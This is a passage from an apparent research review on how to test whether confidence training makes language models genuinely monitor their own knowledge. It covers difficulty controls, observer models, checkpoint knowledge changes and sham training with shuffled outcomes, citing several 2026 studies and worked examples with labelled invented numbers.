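Here $q$ is the stated confidence, $h$ is the share of people who get the question wrong, and $m$ is the share of other models that do. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how well confidence still predicts success among equally difficult questions, so it should rise if the reports come to reflect more than difficulty. Without $m$, the test would be too easy to pass, because how hard a question is for people is a poor predictor of whether a strong model gets it wrong. Both shares must come from many test-takers, or $\beta$ can partly reflect difficulty that the shares failed to capture.

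A correlation over all questions can be misleading. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models' confidence correlated at 0.31 with the fame of the question's subject. This came entirely from the difference between two groups, as models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame. It still correlated with whether the model had known the particular fact, but only at 0.13, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

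Another way to measure the same thing is to see how much a model's report improves an outside prediction. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks models whether a suggested answer in the prompt influenced their own. A classifier given only the question and the suggestion predicted the influence with an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the model's own statement raised this to 0.87 (95% interval for the gain: 0.04 to 0.18). But when the classifier was also told whether the suggestion was correct, it reached 0.91, and the statement added only 0.03. The apparent value of a model's report can shrink a great deal when the outside predictor has better information, so a weak control for difficulty will make the model's self-knowledge look greater than it is.

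Comparing several attempts at the same question removes the effect of difficulty altogether. Hathidara applied this to agents that carry out household tasks, play text adventures and shop online. At every step, the agent states how likely it is to complete the task. A pooled AUROC compares any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one, so it mixes together how easy the task is, how well the attempt is going, and how far along it is.

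A predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output had a higher AUROC than the trained agent's confidence in two of the three settings (0.79 vs. 0.68 and 0.86 vs. 0.72) and a lower one in the third (0.80 vs. 0.85). When Hathidara controlled for both variables, the trained agent's confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's confidence was near chance. Studies of reasoning models should also control for trace length.

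Hathidara then trained agents on live tasks, with six attempts at each, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and step. The trained agent could predict from the start which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task, though some early signal appeared in the text adventures. Most of the gain was therefore in ranking tasks by difficulty. The evidence on attempts is limited because few tasks had both successes and failures in the two versions being compared.

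### Training an observer on the same records

After these controls, confidence may still reflect the model's own record of successes and failures, which an outsider could learn too. The study therefore needs an observer, trained on as many of the model's graded attempts as the model itself saw. Call the model's AUROC in predicting its own success $S$ and the observer's $O$. The self-advantage is $S-O$, and the quantity of interest is how much it grows:

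$$(S_{\text{after}}-O_{\text{after}})-(S_{\text{before}}-O_{\text{before}})$$

In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts itself | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| Case 1: the observer predicts it | 0.59 | 0.74 | +0.15 |
| Case 1: self-advantage | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Case 2: the observer predicts it | 0.59 | 0.66 | +0.07 |
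| Case 2: self-advantage | 0.01 | 0.09 | +0.08 |

The model's reports improve equally in both cases, so researchers couldn't tell the cases apart without an observer. In Case 1, the observer improved just as much using the same records. This suggests that the model got better at predicting which questions are difficult for it, as anyone with its record could. In Case 2, the observer matched only about half of the model's gain, which would be expected if the model's self-monitoring had improved.

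With 2,000 questions, half of them answered correctly, the 95% interval around each change in self-advantage would be roughly ±0.03 if the model's and the observer's results are moderately correlated. The interval would then run from −0.03 to 0.03 in Case 1 and from 0.05 to 0.11 in Case 2. With only 200 questions, the Case 2 interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.19, which is too wide to distinguish the two cases. Real advantages may be smaller. Ashuach and colleagues found differences of 0.015 to 0.034 on factual questions, and a study would need about 11,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02.

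These intervals account only for the choice of questions, but results can also differ when the same model is trained twice. When Hathidara repeated one training method with a different random seed, the AUROC was 0.68 instead of 0.61, and with another method it was 0.88 instead of 0.80. These differences are as large as the whole effect in Case 2, so the study needs several training runs for both the model and the observer.

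The observer must have seen as many graded attempts as the model, both before and after training. In the example, neither had seen any before training, and both had seen the same number afterwards. Suppose the researchers had instead given the observer its graded attempts from the beginning, and its AUROC was 0.73 before training and 0.74 after. The self-advantage would have grown from −0.13 to +0.01, but only because the model caught up with an observer that already had the records. Such records help an outsider a great deal. Blandfort and Pawar found that models given a history of their own behaviour predicted what they would do with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same histories, reached 0.28.

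If a reasoning model reports its confidence at the end, the observer should also see the reasoning trace and the answer. Otherwise the model might predict itself better than the observer does just because it has read more text. Neither an unrelated model nor a near-copy is an ideal observer, so researchers can train two different models, each to predict both itself and the other. This at least averages out any difference in general ability.

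The study should also report results separately for questions on which the models disagree, where knowing how hard a question is for models in general helps the observer less. Ashuach and colleagues trained their probes on all questions and used the disagreements only for testing. If they had trained only on disagreements, a probe could have succeeded by predicting the other model's result and reversing it, because one model was right whenever the other was wrong. To avoid putting the observer at a disadvantage, researchers could choose questions on which a panel of additional models splits about evenly. Since models disagree on only about a fifth to a quarter of questions, the error bars will be at least twice as wide as those for the full set.

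### The nearest existing studies

There appears to be no published study that runs an observer test on a reasoning model both before and after confidence training. The closest is *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026), which tested models that answer questions about images. Kim and Moon asked 27 open models and six commercial ones to predict their accuracy on different kinds of task, such as counting objects or reading charts, before attempting any test questions. Of the 26 open models in this analysis, 23 overestimated their accuracy, with an average prediction of 84% and an average accuracy of 72%. The open models' predictions were also little better than chance at identifying which of two kinds of task a model would find harder. They were right 52% of the time, while the average accuracy of the other models identified the harder task 94% of the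 time.

To look for knowledge specific to each model, they used the other models' average accuracy to predict the model's accuracy and its forecasts, then correlated the residuals. The average correlation was 0.12 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.28). It was −0.01 when they replaced each model's forecasts with those that other models had made about themselves. The difference of 0.13 was not quite statistically significant.

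Kim and Moon then trained models to predict their own accuracy and tested them on new kinds of task. The models learned how accurate they were overall. Models trained to predict another model's accuracy learned that model's level instead, so the training taught something specific to the model being predicted. But the models trained on their own accuracy identified the harder of two new kinds of task only 48% to 68% of the time, and those trained on another model's accuracy did equally well. This resembles Case 1, except that the models learned even less about difficulty.

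The missing information became available once the models started answering questions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of every kind, without telling it which answers were right, and averaged the probability it gave to its own answers. These averages tracked the model's particular weaknesses, with a correlation of 0.26. Forecasting before any attempt is therefore a hard test, and a reasoning model might do better if it reports its confidence after working on a problem.

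The tie that Karvonen and colleagues found between self-prediction and an observer's prediction also came after training that had substantially improved the models' self-predictions.

### Changing what the model knows

A model that has memorised which questions it tends to fail should give outdated confidence reports once it learns the answers. To test for this, researchers can finish the confidence training, then teach the model new facts in one subject using text that contains no confidence reports. They should also make it forget or mislearn some facts it used to know, because otherwise a model that became more confident about the whole subject would pass. If the model is monitoring its own knowledge, its confidence should rise on the newly learned facts, fall on the lost ones and stay about the same in an untouched subject.

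In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this test on checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They trained an adapter to state confidence for early checkpoints of three open models, then applied it to later checkpoints, which had more knowledge. The most revealing questions were those that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong.

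Ordinary scores hardly reflect such changes. When the researchers reused an early checkpoint's confidence for the later checkpoints' answers, the AUROC over all trivia questions was still about 0.83, because the checkpoints mostly knew the same facts. On questions where correctness had changed, it was exactly 0.50, since confidence that stays the same can't be higher when the answer is right. The table gives AUROC on those questions.

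| | Olmo 3 7B | Marin 8B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old confidence reused | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| More confidence for later checkpoints, whatever the question | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Early checkpoint judges the new answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Adapter from early checkpoints, used on later ones | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Adapter trained on the later checkpoints | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The third row controls for subject knowledge, which may let an early checkpoint identify a good answer without access to a later checkpoint's state. The transferred adapter beat this control by 0.02 in one model and 0.06 in another, but did worse in the third model. Confidence therefore followed the change in knowledge only weakly, if at all.

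The probability that each checkpoint gave to its own answer was a more dependable guide. Its AUROCs were 0.73, 0.82 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.70 when an early checkpoint supplied the probabilities. This makes sense because the current model computes these probabilities afresh, whereas an adapter may have learned features that mattered only in the checkpoint it was trained on.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained an adapter on two checkpoints at once, using true outcomes for one and random outcomes for the other. Its performance generally collapsed on the checkpoint with random outcomes but did not drop on the other. Evidently, a confidence report can be accurate for one version of a model and nearly useless for another.

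Yax and colleagues compared their models' trained confidence with accuracy and with consistency, meaning how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. For Qwen3.5-9B on new medical topics, confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, it correlated at 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. They suggest that the models learn how often they are right on questions near the training data, as an observer could, and rely on their consistency elsewhere.

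If the trained model's confidence reflects how consistent its answers are, a test of self-monitoring should include questions that it reliably gets wrong in the same way. The model was often highly confident in its answers to such questions in the medical set. Judging its own consistency is arguably a form of self-monitoring, but it can't reveal an error the model makes every time. An observer might also be able to predict the model's consistency from the question, but the study didn't test this.

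### Asking in a form the model hasn't practised

A model that has learned to assess its answers should be able to use that ability in more than one way. After training it to state its confidence as a percentage, researchers can have it choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right, delegate questions to a teammate, or decide which answers to recheck. They should run the same tasks before training, since models sometimes already make better choices than their stated confidence suggests.

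A smaller test is to change the confidence scale. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which over 75% of confidence reports on a 0–100 scale fell on three values, and a 0–20 scale gave consistently better M-ratios. If the gain from training disappears when the scale changes, the model has mainly learned which numbers to write.

Success on a task the model has not practised is stronger evidence than failure. Failure, as with GPT-4.1-mini, may only mean that the model needs practice in reporting information it already has.

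### Sham training with shuffled outcomes

Some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself, for example because the model learns to follow the reporting format. Hathidara checked this with a control agent rewarded for completing tasks and for reporting its confidence in the right format, regardless of the number. Its AUROC over the early steps of the household tasks rose by 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.05. Four rewards for accurate confidence produced gains of 0.05 to 0.10. The smallest gain had an interval from 0.00 to 0.09, so it isn't clearly better than the control's.

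Sham training is a closer match. A copy of the model gets the same questions, number of training steps and confidence reward, but its confidence is scored against shuffled outcomes. RLCR also gives a separate point for a right answer, which must still depend on the true outcome, or the sham training would make the model's answers worse too.

What the copy can learn depends on how researchers shuffle the outcomes. Suppose a model solves one problem in eight of ten attempts and another in two of ten. If researchers shuffle outcomes across all the attempts, the copy gets the most reward by stating 50% every time, so it can learn the format and its average accuracy but not which problems are harder. If they shuffle only among attempts at the same problem, it gets the most reward by stating 80% on the easier problem and 20% on the harder one. It can then learn which problems it tends to fail,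 but it isn't rewarded for distinguishing correct attempts from incorrect ones at the same problem.

Using both kinds of sham training would show how much of a gain like the one in the worked example comes from each source. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AUROC is 0.60 before training, 0.62 after shuffling across problems, 0.73 after shuffling within problems, and 0.75 after real training. Of the total gain of 0.15, 0.02 would come from the format and general practice, 0.11 from knowledge of which problems are difficult, and only 0.02 from learning to tell whether a particular attempt had gone wrong.
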